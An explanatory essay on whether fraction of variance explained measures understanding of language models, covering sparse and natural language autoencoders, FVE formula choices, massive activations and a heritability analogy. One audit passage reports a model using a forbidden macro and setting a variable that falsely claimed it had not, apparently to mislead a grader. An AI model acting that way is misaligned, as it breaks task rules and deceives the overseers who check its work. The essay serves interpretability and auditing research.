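# Is the fraction of variance explained a sound measure of how much of a model we understand?

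## Activations, sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists in many stages and turns the result back into text. The intermediate lists hold whatever the model has computed about its input, but nobody can read them directly. Interpretability researchers build tools that translate these lists into a readable form, and they often grade the translation by the fraction of variance explained (FVE). To compute it, they rebuild the lists from the translation and measure how much of the variation among the original lists the rebuilt ones capture. A score of 1 means the rebuilt lists match the originals exactly, and 0 means they are no more accurate than guessing the average list every time.

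A tool that scores 0.7 on fraction of variance explained rebuilds 70% of the variance in a model's internal states. It seems doubtful that the tool's users therefore understand 70% of the model, but milder versions of this inference are harder to dismiss. They have some practical importance, because Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses such tools when it checks new models for dangerous tendencies before release.

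### What there is to read

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. The list starts as a representation of that token, and a stack of layers then adds to it in turn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a standard layer as making two additions to this list. An attention module adds information from other positions in the text, and then a small network called a multi-layer perceptron transforms what has accumulated at that one position and adds the result. The residual stream after layer 20 is therefore the starting list plus everything the first 20 layers added. An activation is the state of this list at one layer and one token position.

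Even a short prompt produces many activations. According to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open model, has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A 100-token prompt therefore produces 3,600 activations, or nearly 15 million numbers.

The 4,096 numbers are hard to interpret mainly because we can't expect each one to track a single recognisable thing. If they did, so that number 12 rose whenever the text concerned dogs, a patient reader could make some progress despite how many there are. Researchers have found that many of the individual numbers inside networks (the "neurons") respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. There is even less reason to expect one number to have one meaning in the residual stream, because nothing in the computation singles out the individual entries of the list. A concept may just as well correspond to a direction, which is a fixed pattern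 across all 4,096 numbers that is present in an activation to a greater or lesser degree. A direction that stands for one concept is called a feature.

The superposition hypothesis is a popular explanation of why single neurons respond to unrelated concepts. It holds that a model represents far more features than its activations have numbers. In a list of 4,096 numbers, only 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another, but vastly more can be at nearly right angles, so a model could fit in the extra features with some interference between them. Barez and colleagues are careful to call this a hypothesis. Such neurons can also arise when features do not outnumber neurons, and there is good evidence that models represent some things in forms other than single directions.

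### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to encode its input in a restricted form and reconstruct the input from that code. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the code can be very long, but only a few of its entries can be nonzero for any one input. This design assumes that all the text on the internet involves an enormous number of concepts, while any single token involves only a few.

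An SAE for a language model works on one activation at a time. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a learned matrix and adds a learned offset, which yields one score for every entry in a large dictionary of directions. Next, nearly all the scores have to go to zero. Older designs achieve this with a penalty during training that grows with the size of the scores; the more recent "top-k" designs simply keep the k largest and discard the rest. The decoder then multiplies each surviving score by its direction and adds up the results:

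x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation, each d is a direction from the dictionary, each f is the score of that direction, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimize the squared distance between x and x̂, plus the penalty if the design has one.

Each dictionary entry starts as a list of numbers, and researchers label it afterwards. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. A researcher collects texts on which an entry scores high and texts on which it scores low, and asks a language model what the high-scoring texts have in common. Entry 31,164,353 in one of Anthropic's dictionaries, for example, scores highest on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. To test a proposed label, a language model marks which of a set of texts contain the concept, and the researcher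 compares those marks with the entry's actual scores. This test has a known weakness. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out, a label can pass because it captures something that only correlates with what the direction does in the model.

The bridge entry comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which showed that the method works on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The team trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million dictionary entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on any token, and the reconstructions explained "at least 65%" of the variance. That figure is a minimum across all three SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the larger dictionaries explained more. About 65% of the entries in the largest SAE were never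 active in a sample of ten million tokens, but the match between the two percentages is a coincidence.

Those SAEs are now old, but researchers still build new ones. The *Qwen-Scope* collection covers every layer of seven Qwen models, with dictionaries of roughly 32,000 to 128,000 entries, of which 50 or 100 are active at a time. Scores for recent SAEs vary widely. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports measurements of several SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. For two layers of the smallest model, these correspond to an FVE between 0.76 and 0.88. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports figures for the same model, on different text, that amount to 0.94 at the first layer and 0.47 at layer 22. A single percentage for the whole model would hide this variation.

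### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the dictionary with ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two additional copies of the language model whose activations researchers want to read. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a text called an explanation, and the other, the reconstructor, turns that text back into an activation.

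The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that requests a description and contains a placeholder. The activation, rescaled by a constant, goes in at the placeholder as if it were the numerical representation of a word. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, totaling fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor is a copy of the model cut off after the layer the activation came from. It processes the explanation inside its own fixed prompt, and a final learned transformation converts its last internal state into an estimate of the original activation. The reconstructor has no access to the original activation or the text that produced it, so anything it recovers about this particular activation has to come through the explanation.

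Two unmodified copies of a model cannot do this. The verbalizer has never received an activation from deep inside a network as input in place of a word, so it produces nonsense. Training therefore begins with a supervised warm start. The researchers cut passages off at random points, recorded the model's activation at the last token, and had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarize each passage. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Claude was told to list the features of the text that a language model would be likely to use in predicting the next words. Because it saw only the passages, its summaries are educated guesses about what an activation might contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The warm start alone typically gives an FVE of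 0.3 to 0.4.

After the warm start, the verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It writes explanations of an activation, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one, and an explanation earns a higher reward the smaller the squared error of the rebuilt activation. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to come closer to the original activations. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style it learned in the warm start. The FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the training adds about the same amount. The NLAs for the three Claude models in the study ended with scores between 0.6 and 0.8, each at a single layer. An NLA for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 processors.

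These scores are close to the 65% for the 2024 SAEs, but we can learn little from comparing them because the models and layers differ. The NLA researchers also rescaled every activation to the same length before computing any error, which removes differences in length as a source of variance.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the NLA's explanations described a verse about a rabbit and included possible endings with that word. The model then ended the line with "rabbit". The same explanations also quoted phrases that were not in the prompt, an error that NLAs make regularly.

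### What the training rewards

Training doesn't reward either kind of autoencoder for being right about the model or for being readable. An SAE's training would be just as successful if no entry in its dictionary meant anything to humans, provided that sums of a few entries came close to the activations. Researchers encourage sparsity in the hope that it leads to meaningful entries, and it often does, but the training objective doesn't measure whether entries are meaningful. Templeton and colleagues call the quantity they minimised "only a proxy" for their goal of finding interpretable features that explain the model's behaviour.

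The point is easier to miss with NLAs because their output is already in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that the objective does not require an explanation to be readable, or even to be related in meaning to the activation. A private code would work equally well if the reconstructor could decode it. In some of their early runs without a warm start, the explanations degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. The English comes from the warm start and from the penalty that keeps the verbalizer close to it.

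The FVE shares this indifference because it is the training objective on another scale. Šekrst and Geld write that it "compares vectors rather than claims". *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that developers validate released NLAs by the same quantity they trained them on. This is slightly unfair to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who also tested whether their explanations contained facts that they knew independently, and found that the explanations improved on this test during training. But such tests are additional evidence, and the FVE does not include their results.

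### Two uses of the score

Researchers can put the FVE to two quite different uses, and an objection to one need not touch the other.

The FVE can serve as a gauge of progress. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports that earlier work judged SAEs mainly by their reconstruction error and by how interpretable their individual features were. In the NLA study, the researchers compare NLAs for different models by plotting test results against the FVE, which they call a "model-agnostic measure of training progress". That describes only how far one tool's training has advanced. It is a stronger claim that a field understands language models better when the FVE of its tools has risen from 0.4 to 0.7.

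The score can also serve as a sign that an audit is complete. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), defines auditing as investigating whether a model is misaligned, which roughly means whether it has aims or tendencies that its developers did not intend. Auditors typically put a model through simulated situations before its release, in which it could do harm, and look for hidden goals or deception that its answers do not reveal. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that NLAs are now common in this work. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, researchers examined a case from training in which the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and set a variable in its script declaring that it had not. The model never mentioned a grader in its written output, but the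 NLA explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead one.

An NLA that finds something like this is useful whatever its FVE, provided that other evidence confirms the finding. The score matters more when the auditors find nothing. They then want to know how much the tool could have missed, and they could misread an FVE of 0.8 as meaning at most a fifth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not make this inference; they treat explanations as hypotheses to check by other methods. The risk is that readers who know the method only from its publicity will make it. Šekrst and Geld warn that a regulator who believes that NLAs reveal a model's true thoughts will treat the absence of a worrying explanation as exoneration. A high FVE would make that mistake seem better supported.

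A rising fraction of variance explained (FVE) could be a fair measure of progress and still be useless as a sign of completeness if the unexplained variance contains what auditors are looking for. Whether the FVE is suitable for either use depends on what a share of variance measures. Geneticists and philosophers have argued about that since the 1970s in the case of heritability, the share of a trait's variation within a population that is statistically attributed to genetic differences. The FVE is also a share of variance over a chosen set of cases, so critics of heritability have already worked out many of the ways that inferring causes or understanding from such a share can fail.

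## How the fraction of variance explained is calculated

Geneticists usually study traits such as height, which is one number per organism, whereas an activation is a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers have to make several choices to calculate how much of the variance in activations a tool explains, and they don't all make the same ones.

Suppose a researcher records N activations at one layer of a model, x₁ to x_N, and a tool rebuilds them as x̂₁ to x̂_N. Let x̄ be the average of the N originals. Then:

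FVE = 1 − Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

Σᵢ means "add up over all N activations". The double bars mean the length of a list, and the square of that length is the sum of its squared entries. The numerator is therefore the sum of the squared reconstruction errors, and the denominator is the sum of the squared distances between the original activations and their average. Dividing both by N gives the mean squared error and the variance without changing the ratio. Many papers report the ratio itself, which is called the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

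The average is the baseline because it has the smallest squared error of any constant guess. A tool can still do worse than this baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) points out that the FVU then rises above 1, which makes the FVE negative.

For example, activations might vary along only two perpendicular directions, with a variance of 99 along the first and 1 along the second. A tool that reconstructs the first direction perfectly and always outputs the average along the second has a mean squared error of 1 against a total variance of 100, so it scores 0.99. But its reconstructions contain no information about the second direction. If that direction represented whether the model's user was lying, nobody could find that information in the reconstructions or tell from the score that it was missing.

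For any number of directions at right angles, the total FVE is the average of the FVEs along each direction, weighted by that direction's share of the variance. The calculation doesn't include how much the model relies on each direction.

### Different formulas under one name

The formula above pools all the tokens before dividing. An alternative is to divide the squared error by the squared distance for each token separately, then average the ratios. The two methods can give different results for the same activations and reconstructions. Suppose one token's activation has a squared distance of 100 from the average and its reconstruction has a squared error of 1, while another token has a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 0.5. Pooling gives 1 − 1.5/101, or about 0.985. The separate ratios are 0.01 and 0.5, which average to 0.255, so the averaged version gives 1 − 0.255, or 0.745.

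Pooling gives the poorly rebuilt token little weight, because that token contributes only 1 of the 101 units of squared distance. Averaging gives both tokens the same weight, but an activation that almost equals the mean activation has a denominator close to zero, so even a trivial error there can dominate the result. It is also hard to say what the averaged figure is a fraction of. SAELens and SAEBench, two popular software packages for training and testing SAEs, have still used the averaged version. When researchers computed both versions for a batch of SAEs, the results were roughly proportional, so either version will usually do for ranking SAEs within a study. However, the ratio differed between neighboring layers, so no fixed factor converts one published figure into the other.

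*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines the FVE through the variance of the errors, summed over the entries of the list. This is nearly the pooled formula, but adding a constant to the errors doesn't change their variance. If a tool's reconstructions were all wrong by the same amount in the same direction, the pooled score would fall and this one would not. SAEs learn a constant term that should remove most of that error, so the two scores will normally be close. Another version computes a separate ratio for each entry and averages the ratios, which gives an entry that barely varies as much weight as one that varies a lot.

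The choice of baseline can matter more. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports "explained variance" for SAEs on five models, but its formula doesn't subtract the average from the activations. The paper acknowledges that the result is a fraction of the activations' squared length. The baseline is then a guess of zero for every entry, which is much easier to beat than a guess of the average. Suppose the average activation has a squared length of 100, the variance around it is 10, and a tool has a mean squared error of 5. The usual FVE is 0.5. With a baseline of zero, the total is 110 and the score is about 0.95. Even a tool that always guesses the average would score about 0.91.

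Other differences in the baseline are minor. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) subtracts the average of the batch it evaluates, whereas *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) subtracts the average of the training data. Any set of activations lies closer to its own average than to any other point, so using the training average can only raise the score, usually by very little.

*Beyond Token Scale* also raises a problem that no choice of baseline solves. Some of its SAEs predict a neighboring stretch of text instead of reconstructing their own input, which is harder, so a low FVE could reflect either a poor SAE or a difficult target. The paper therefore divides each SAE's FVE by that of a reference model with the same inputs and targets. An SAE with an FVE of 0.3 would score 0.75 if the reference model's FVE were 0.4. This correction is sensible, but readers could mistake the resulting ratio for an FVE.

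### Unit length and cosine similarity

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the pooled formula with the average as the baseline, but they first scale every activation to a length of 1. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, do the same with the activations they train SAEs on. Scaling stops a few very long activations from dominating the sums. This was a concern for the NLAs because Gemma-3-27B has rare activations that are far longer than the rest, and in early experiments on that model Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a heavy tail of large errors.

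There are good reasons to scale activations, but scaling changes the variance that the FVE is a fraction of. The same problem arises in regression, where the FVE is called R-squared. The University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?* gives an example in which taking the logarithm of the outcome fixes a model's faulty assumptions but lowers its R-squared to about 0.05. R-squared therefore cannot be compared between models that transform the outcome differently. For the same reason, a score of 0.7 on scaled activations may be better or worse than 0.7 on unscaled ones.

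Scaling brings the FVE closer to cosine similarity, another common measure of reconstruction. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between an activation and its reconstruction, averaged over tokens. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. When both have length 1, the squared error is 2 minus twice the cosine. Suppose the average of the scaled activations has a squared length of 0.5, which leaves a variance of 0.5. A tool with an average cosine of 0.9 then has a mean squared error of 0.2 and an FVE of 0.6. Unlike the FVE, cosine similarity has no baseline, so a tool that always outputs the direction of the average has an average cosine of 0.71, although its output contains no information about any particular activation.

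FVE and cosine similarity can rank tools differently on unscaled activations. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) reports both for SAEs on twelve image-processing models. The SAE for DINOv2-B has an FVE of 0.96 and a cosine similarity of 0.91. For DeiT3-S, the FVE is lower, at 0.88, but the cosine similarity is higher, at 0.94. Unusually long activations probably cause this difference. On these outliers alone, the DINOv2-B SAE has an FVE of 0.999. They raise the pooled FVE because they hold so much of the variance, but each counts as only one token in the average cosine similarity.

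### What "explained" means here

Statisticians also say that one variable explains part of the variance of another, without referring to any particular tool. "Latitude explains 60% of the variance in temperature between towns" means that the variance in temperature among towns at the same latitude is, on average, 40% of the total. This can be true even if nobody has a good formula for predicting temperature from latitude.

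The FVE of an NLA depends on the reconstructor as well as the explanations. A better reconstructor might get a higher score from the same explanations, so the score is best read as a lower bound on how far they narrow down the activation. A low score could be due to the verbalizer, the reconstructor or both.

Neither use of "explained" requires anyone to understand anything. Latitude could explain 60% of the variance in temperature even if nobody knew why the poles are cold. "Predicted" would be a better word, and "rebuilt" would be better still for autoencoders.

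### Massive activations

The variances of 99 and 1 in the example are about right for many language models, and in some the variance is even more concentrated in one direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan studied ten models, from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. For each model, they found the first principal component of the activations at a middle layer, the direction along which the activations vary most. It accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

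The cause is what researchers call massive activations. At a few tokens, often including the first token of a text, a handful of the activation's entries have enormous values that depend little on the text's content. Attention modules in later layers attend heavily to these tokens. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* reports that these activations are ten to a hundred times as long as any other. At layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the SAEs' reconstruction error, so the paper excludes these tokens from its scores. Models acquire the pattern in training. In Pythia-160M, a small research model, the dominant direction holds about 5% of the variance when the text enters the network and 93% a few layers later. In untrained copies, it never holds much more than 5%.

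Delisle and Tan trained top-k SAEs on these activations, with 64 entries active at a time, and split the FVU into two parts. Let w₁ be the dominant direction's share of the variance, FVU₁ the unexplained fraction along that direction, and FVU_rest the unexplained fraction of everything else. Because the FVU is a weighted average over directions:

FVU = w₁ · FVU₁ + (1 − w₁) · FVU_rest

The SAEs rebuild the dominant direction almost perfectly. Errors along it make up less than 0.3% of the total error, so the term with FVU₁ is negligible. What remains is FVU = (1 − w₁) · FVU_rest, and therefore:

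FVU_rest ≈ FVU / (1 − w₁)

In the example with two directions, w₁ is 0.99, so the factor 1/(1 − w₁) is 100. An unexplained fraction of 0.01 overall becomes 1 outside the wide direction, which is correct, since the tool explained nothing there. For Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is about 0.9989 and the factor is close to 900. The SAEs leave only 0.04% of the total variance unexplained, but 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The approximation is accurate to within 0.2% in all nine models on which the two researchers checked it. Their measurements for six of these models are as follows:

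| Model | Share of variance on the dominant direction | FVE | FVE outside the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.9996 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.996 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.992 | 0.74 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.991 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.953 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.933 | 0.78 |

The usual FVE overstates how well all of these SAEs perform, and it also ranks them in the wrong order. The Qwen-2.5-7B SAE has the highest usual FVE in the table but the lowest FVE outside the dominant direction, while the Gemma-2-9B SAE moves from last to third when the dominant direction is excluded.

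One argument for giving the dominant direction so much weight is that the models need it. When Delisle and Tan fixed Qwen-2.5-7B's activations at their average along this direction, the model's prediction loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 2.6 to 8.4. But the direction has very little to do with the content of the text. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, replacing each activation's value along it with the average for that position in the text barely changed the loss. Delisle and Tan also trained simple classifiers to identify properties such as sentiment or news topic from GPT-2's activations. The classifiers were right 80% of the time with or without the dominant direction, and 38% of the time with that direction alone, so about 97% of the variance contributed almost nothing to these tasks.

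### Features that do not recur

Massive activations also distort a second standard measurement, which ranks SAE features by importance. Researchers set one feature at a time to zero in the reconstruction, feed the result back into the model and record how much worse its predictions get. Delisle and Tan tested whether GPT-2 features reappeared in a second SAE trained on the same data from a different random starting point. They counted a feature as found again if the second SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Of the 50 most important features, 47 failed this test, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random, although one would expect the most important features to be the most stable.

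An SAE can rebuild the dominant direction with a single feature that points along it, or with two features that lean away from it by the same angle on opposite sides. When the SAE adds equal amounts of the two, their sideways parts cancel and only the dominant direction is left. This works for any angle less than 90 degrees and for any of the thousands of sideways directions, so there are infinitely many exact solutions. A top-k SAE limits how many features are active but not how large their scores are, and nothing in its training favors one solution over another. The solution it reaches therefore depends on the random starting point.

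This also explains why such features appear important. If one feature of a leaning pair goes to zero, nothing cancels the other's sideways part, and the reconstruction gains a large error in an arbitrary direction. For features that lean by 80 degrees, removing one produces about eight times the squared error of removing both. Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only the sideways part of each of the top 50 features, leaving the dominant direction intact. In four models, that alone reproduced between 88% and 100% of the damage.

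In a further test, they added a small penalty on the size of the scores. Leaning features need larger scores to have the same effect, so the penalty should favor features that point along the dominant direction, or at least make the choice between solutions less arbitrary. On GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run rose from 6% to 95%, while the FVE was 0.995 both with and without the penalty. The two kinds of SAE would give researchers quite different lists of what matters most inside GPT-2, and the FVE wouldn't show that the list from the SAE without the penalty would mostly change in a second training run.

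### Removing the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract the dominant direction from every activation, train the SAE on what is left, and add the direction back to the reconstruction before returning it to the model. In the models where the important features had been unusually unstable, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In the two Gemma models, where most of these features already recurred, the share rose only slightly.

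The remedy also improved reconstruction. The unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1% to 5% in the other models. Replacing Qwen's real activations with reconstructions harmed its predictions 44% less than before. On a massive activation, a standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active features for the dominant direction, and the remedy lets those features represent the rest of the activation instead. Part of the gain comes from the one extra number that the method stores for each activation. When the features and this number together are limited to 64, nearly all of the improvement remains in Qwen, and 68% to 80% remains in the other three models tested.

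For Qwen-2.5-7B, the usual FVE rose only from 0.9996 to 0.9998. An engineer watching it would have no reason to think that the SAE had just cut its error by a third on nearly everything the text is about.

Across whole dictionaries, between 44% and 68% of features recur with or without the remedy, so massive activations are only one reason SAEs differ from run to run. The remedy made the top features easier for language models to describe in the five models where the problem was worst, but harder in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Classifiers that used 20 SAE features did about equally well either way. For researchers who don't want to retrain, Delisle and Tan suggest excluding from the importance ranking any features that point partly along the dominant direction. This makes the ranking about as stable as retraining does, but it can't improve the reconstructions.

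### What a score has to come with

Delisle and Tan also examined SAEs released by other groups, and not all of them had this problem. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, the unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction was typically 2% to 5% higher than the total unexplained fraction. In Gemma Scope 2, it was about twice the total. Much of the difference comes from how each group prepared the activations. OpenAI's SAEs scale each activation before encoding it. For one of them, the unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction is 1.03 times the total on scaled activations and 10.9 times the total on the original ones.

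Which tokens are included can matter just as much to the FVE. Qwen-Scope excluded extremely long activations from training. When Delisle and Tan tested one of its SAEs at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B on all tokens, the FVE was −0.02, slightly worse than guessing the average. After they dropped the longest 0.8% of activations, the same SAE scored 0.76. Leaving out the first token of each text cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but leaves it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

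Passage length also affects the FVE. A published SAE for Pythia-160M scored 0.98 on passages of 128 tokens and 0.88 on passages of 2,049 tokens, where first tokens are much rarer. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that the SAE reconstructs long passages less well, but outside the dominant direction its score rose slightly, from 0.81 to 0.82.

An FVE of 0.8 means little unless researchers also state which formula and baseline they used and whether they scaled the activations. They have to name the layer, since in Pythia-1.4B the dominant direction accounts for over 90% of the variance at the middle layer and 11% at the last. They also have to describe the kind of text the tokens come from, how long the passages are, and whether first tokens and outliers are included. Without these details, the score can't be compared with another. It would help if researchers also reported the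 dominant direction's share of the variance, w₁. As long as the tool reconstructs that direction well, readers could then divide the FVU by 1 − w₁ to estimate how much of the remaining variance is unexplained.

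## Why Lewontin denied that shares of variance measure causes

A direction can account for nearly all the variance in a model's activations and still have little to do with the text. Geneticists faced this difference between variance and importance long before interpretability researchers did. They have been dividing the variance of traits between genes and environments for about a century, and have often argued bitterly with philosophers about what the division means.

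### Heritability

The usual way to calculate heritability, the genetic share of a trait's variance in a population, is the analysis of variance, which the statistician R. A. Fisher introduced in 1918. Lu and Bourrat (2022), in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, illustrate the method with an imaginary population of plants. Each plant has one of two genotypes (genetic make-ups) and grows at one of three temperatures, with equal numbers in all six combinations. The average heights are:

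| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Genotype 2 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 20 |

The variance of these heights is 41.7. The variance of the two genotype averages, 10 and 20, is 25, and the variance of the three temperature averages is 16.7. The two parts add up to the total, so the heritability is 25/41.7, or 0.6.

This figure is also an FVE. If someone knows only the genotype of each plant and always guesses the average height for that genotype, the mean squared error of the guesses is 16.7, and 1 − 16.7/41.7 is 0.6. Heritability in this sense is the FVE of the best possible guess from genotype alone, so the arguments about it are relevant to the FVE of an autoencoder.

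Geneticists call this version broad-sense heritability because it counts every kind of genetic effect. Breeders need a narrower figure, since a parent passes on only one of its two copies of each gene. Suppose plants with two copies of variant *a* are 1 unit tall and plants with two copies of variant *A* are 2 units tall. If plants with one of each are 1.5 units tall, each copy of *A* adds half a unit, and offspring that inherit the copy inherit the advantage. If they are 2 units tall instead, the effect of one copy depends on the other, which the offspring may not get. Narrow-sense heritability includes only the variance from additive effects, in which each copy contributes a fixed amount.

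According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*, evolutionary biologists and animal breeders often use the narrow figure to predict how a trait will respond to selection. The prediction is a simple multiplication:

response = narrow-sense heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the difference between the average of the selected parents and that of the whole population. If the heritability of height is 0.4 and a breeder uses only plants that average 10 cm above the population average, the next generation should be about 4 cm taller. Nobody in the dispute objects to using heritability to make this kind of prediction.

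Geneticists can clone plants and grow them in different places, but for human traits they have to rely on comparisons such as those between twins. Identical twins share essentially all their genes and fraternal twins about half, while both kinds usually share a home. The standard formula therefore estimates heritability by doubling the difference between the correlations for the two kinds of twins. If the heights of identical twins correlate at 0.95 and those of fraternal twins at 0.55, the heritability of height is 2 × (0.95 − 0.55), or 0.8. A researcher can get this result without identifying any genes or knowing what they do.

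### Jensen and the heritability of IQ

The evolutionary geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a paper he first published in 1974, set out the case against reading such figures as measures of causation. Much of the technical content was not new. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry suggests that he was passing on the received wisdom of population geneticists to a wider audience, and it traces similar arguments back to Fisher himself and to the biologist Lancelot Hogben in the 1930s. The wider audience needed it because of an article that the psychologist Arthur Jensen had published in 1969, *How Much Can We Boost IQ and Scholastic Achievement?*

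Jensen put the heritability of IQ at about 80% and inferred that genes were the main determinant of intellectual ability. He then turned to the gap in average scores between black and white Americans. According to the neuroscientist Steven Rose, in a commentary printed with the reprint of Lewontin's paper, Jensen argued that because IQ is so heritable, the gap is too large for environmental differences to explain and must be partly genetic. Jensen's own wording was more guarded. Dissent's *Race and IQ* quotes him as calling it "a not unreasonable hypothesis" that genetic factors were strongly implicated in the gap.

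The heritability figure doesn't support even the guarded version. *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited* (Taylor, 2006) retells a simple illustration of Lewontin's. A gardener takes two handfuls of seed from the same genetically varied stock and plants them in two pots of washed sand. One pot gets a complete nutrient solution and the other gets one without nitrogen. Conditions within each pot are uniform, so height differences within a pot are all genetic. The difference between the pots comes entirely from the nitrogen. With plausible heights that Taylor made up, the choice of pot accounts for 75% of the variance across both pots.

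Jensen needed a further premise to infer a genetic difference between groups from heritability within them. He had to assume that any environmental differences between the groups are of the same kind as those within each group, so that their effect can be predicted from the variance within groups. The missing nitrogen violates this premise, and racial discrimination might well violate it too. *The Bell Curve*, a bestseller by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, revived the inference in 1994, and Block (1995) called it fallacious in *How heritability misleads about race*.

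### Bricks and mortar

Lewontin's 1974 paper is more about the method than about race. He begins with a single individual, and thinks it makes no sense to say that so many inches of a man's height come from his genes and so many from his upbringing. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid, because each would have built his part without the other. But genes and environments are like one man mixing the mortar while the other lays the bricks. It would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks, because there would be no wall without both men, and no part of it is the work of only one.

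Geneticists had long accepted this, and the analysis of variance was their way around it. Instead of dividing up one person's height, they divide up the amount by which people differ from the average. Lewontin writes the division like this:

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e

Y is one organism's trait value and μ is the population average. G is the average for organisms with the same genotype, and E is the average for organisms in the same environment. GE, the interaction, is any further deviation shared by organisms with the same genotype and environment, and e is the remaining deviation. For a plant with genotype 2 at temperature 3 in the table above, the equation is 25 − 15 = (20 − 15) + (20 − 15) + 0 + 0.

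Lewontin objects that every term in the equation is an amount of the trait, such as centimeters of height, rather than a cause, such as a temperature or a gene. He calls the equation a tautology because the definitions of the interaction term GE and the residual e guarantee that the two sides balance whatever the data are. The environmental term may be small because the organism is insensitive to temperature or because the temperature hardly varied, and anyone considering changing the temperature needs to know which.

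The same ambiguity affects the genetic term. A trait's genetic variance can be small because genes have little influence on it, or because everyone in the population has the same versions of the genes that strongly influence it. The number of legs people have is an extreme case. Genes are essential for growing two legs, but most of the variation among people comes from accidents and surgery, so the heritability is close to zero.

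Another problem is that G and E are averages over a particular population. G is the average for a genotype across the environments in which its members happen to live, and E is the average for an environment across the genotypes that happen to be there. If the mix of genotypes and environments changes, so do the averages and the shares of variance, which is why Lewontin calls the analysis "local". *Diversity and its causes* points out, in discussing Lewontin's work, that it is unclear which mix would give the true shares. It could be an even spread of genotypes and environments, a spread that suits the researcher's interests, or the one that history has produced.

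### Norms of reaction

Lewontin thinks geneticists should instead study the norm of reaction, a curve that shows what trait value a genotype produces in each environment. In the table of plants, the norm for genotype 1 runs from 5 to 15 as the temperature changes, and the norm for genotype 2 runs from 15 to 25. These two curves are parallel, but Lewontin's argument depends on the possibility that real curves are not parallel.

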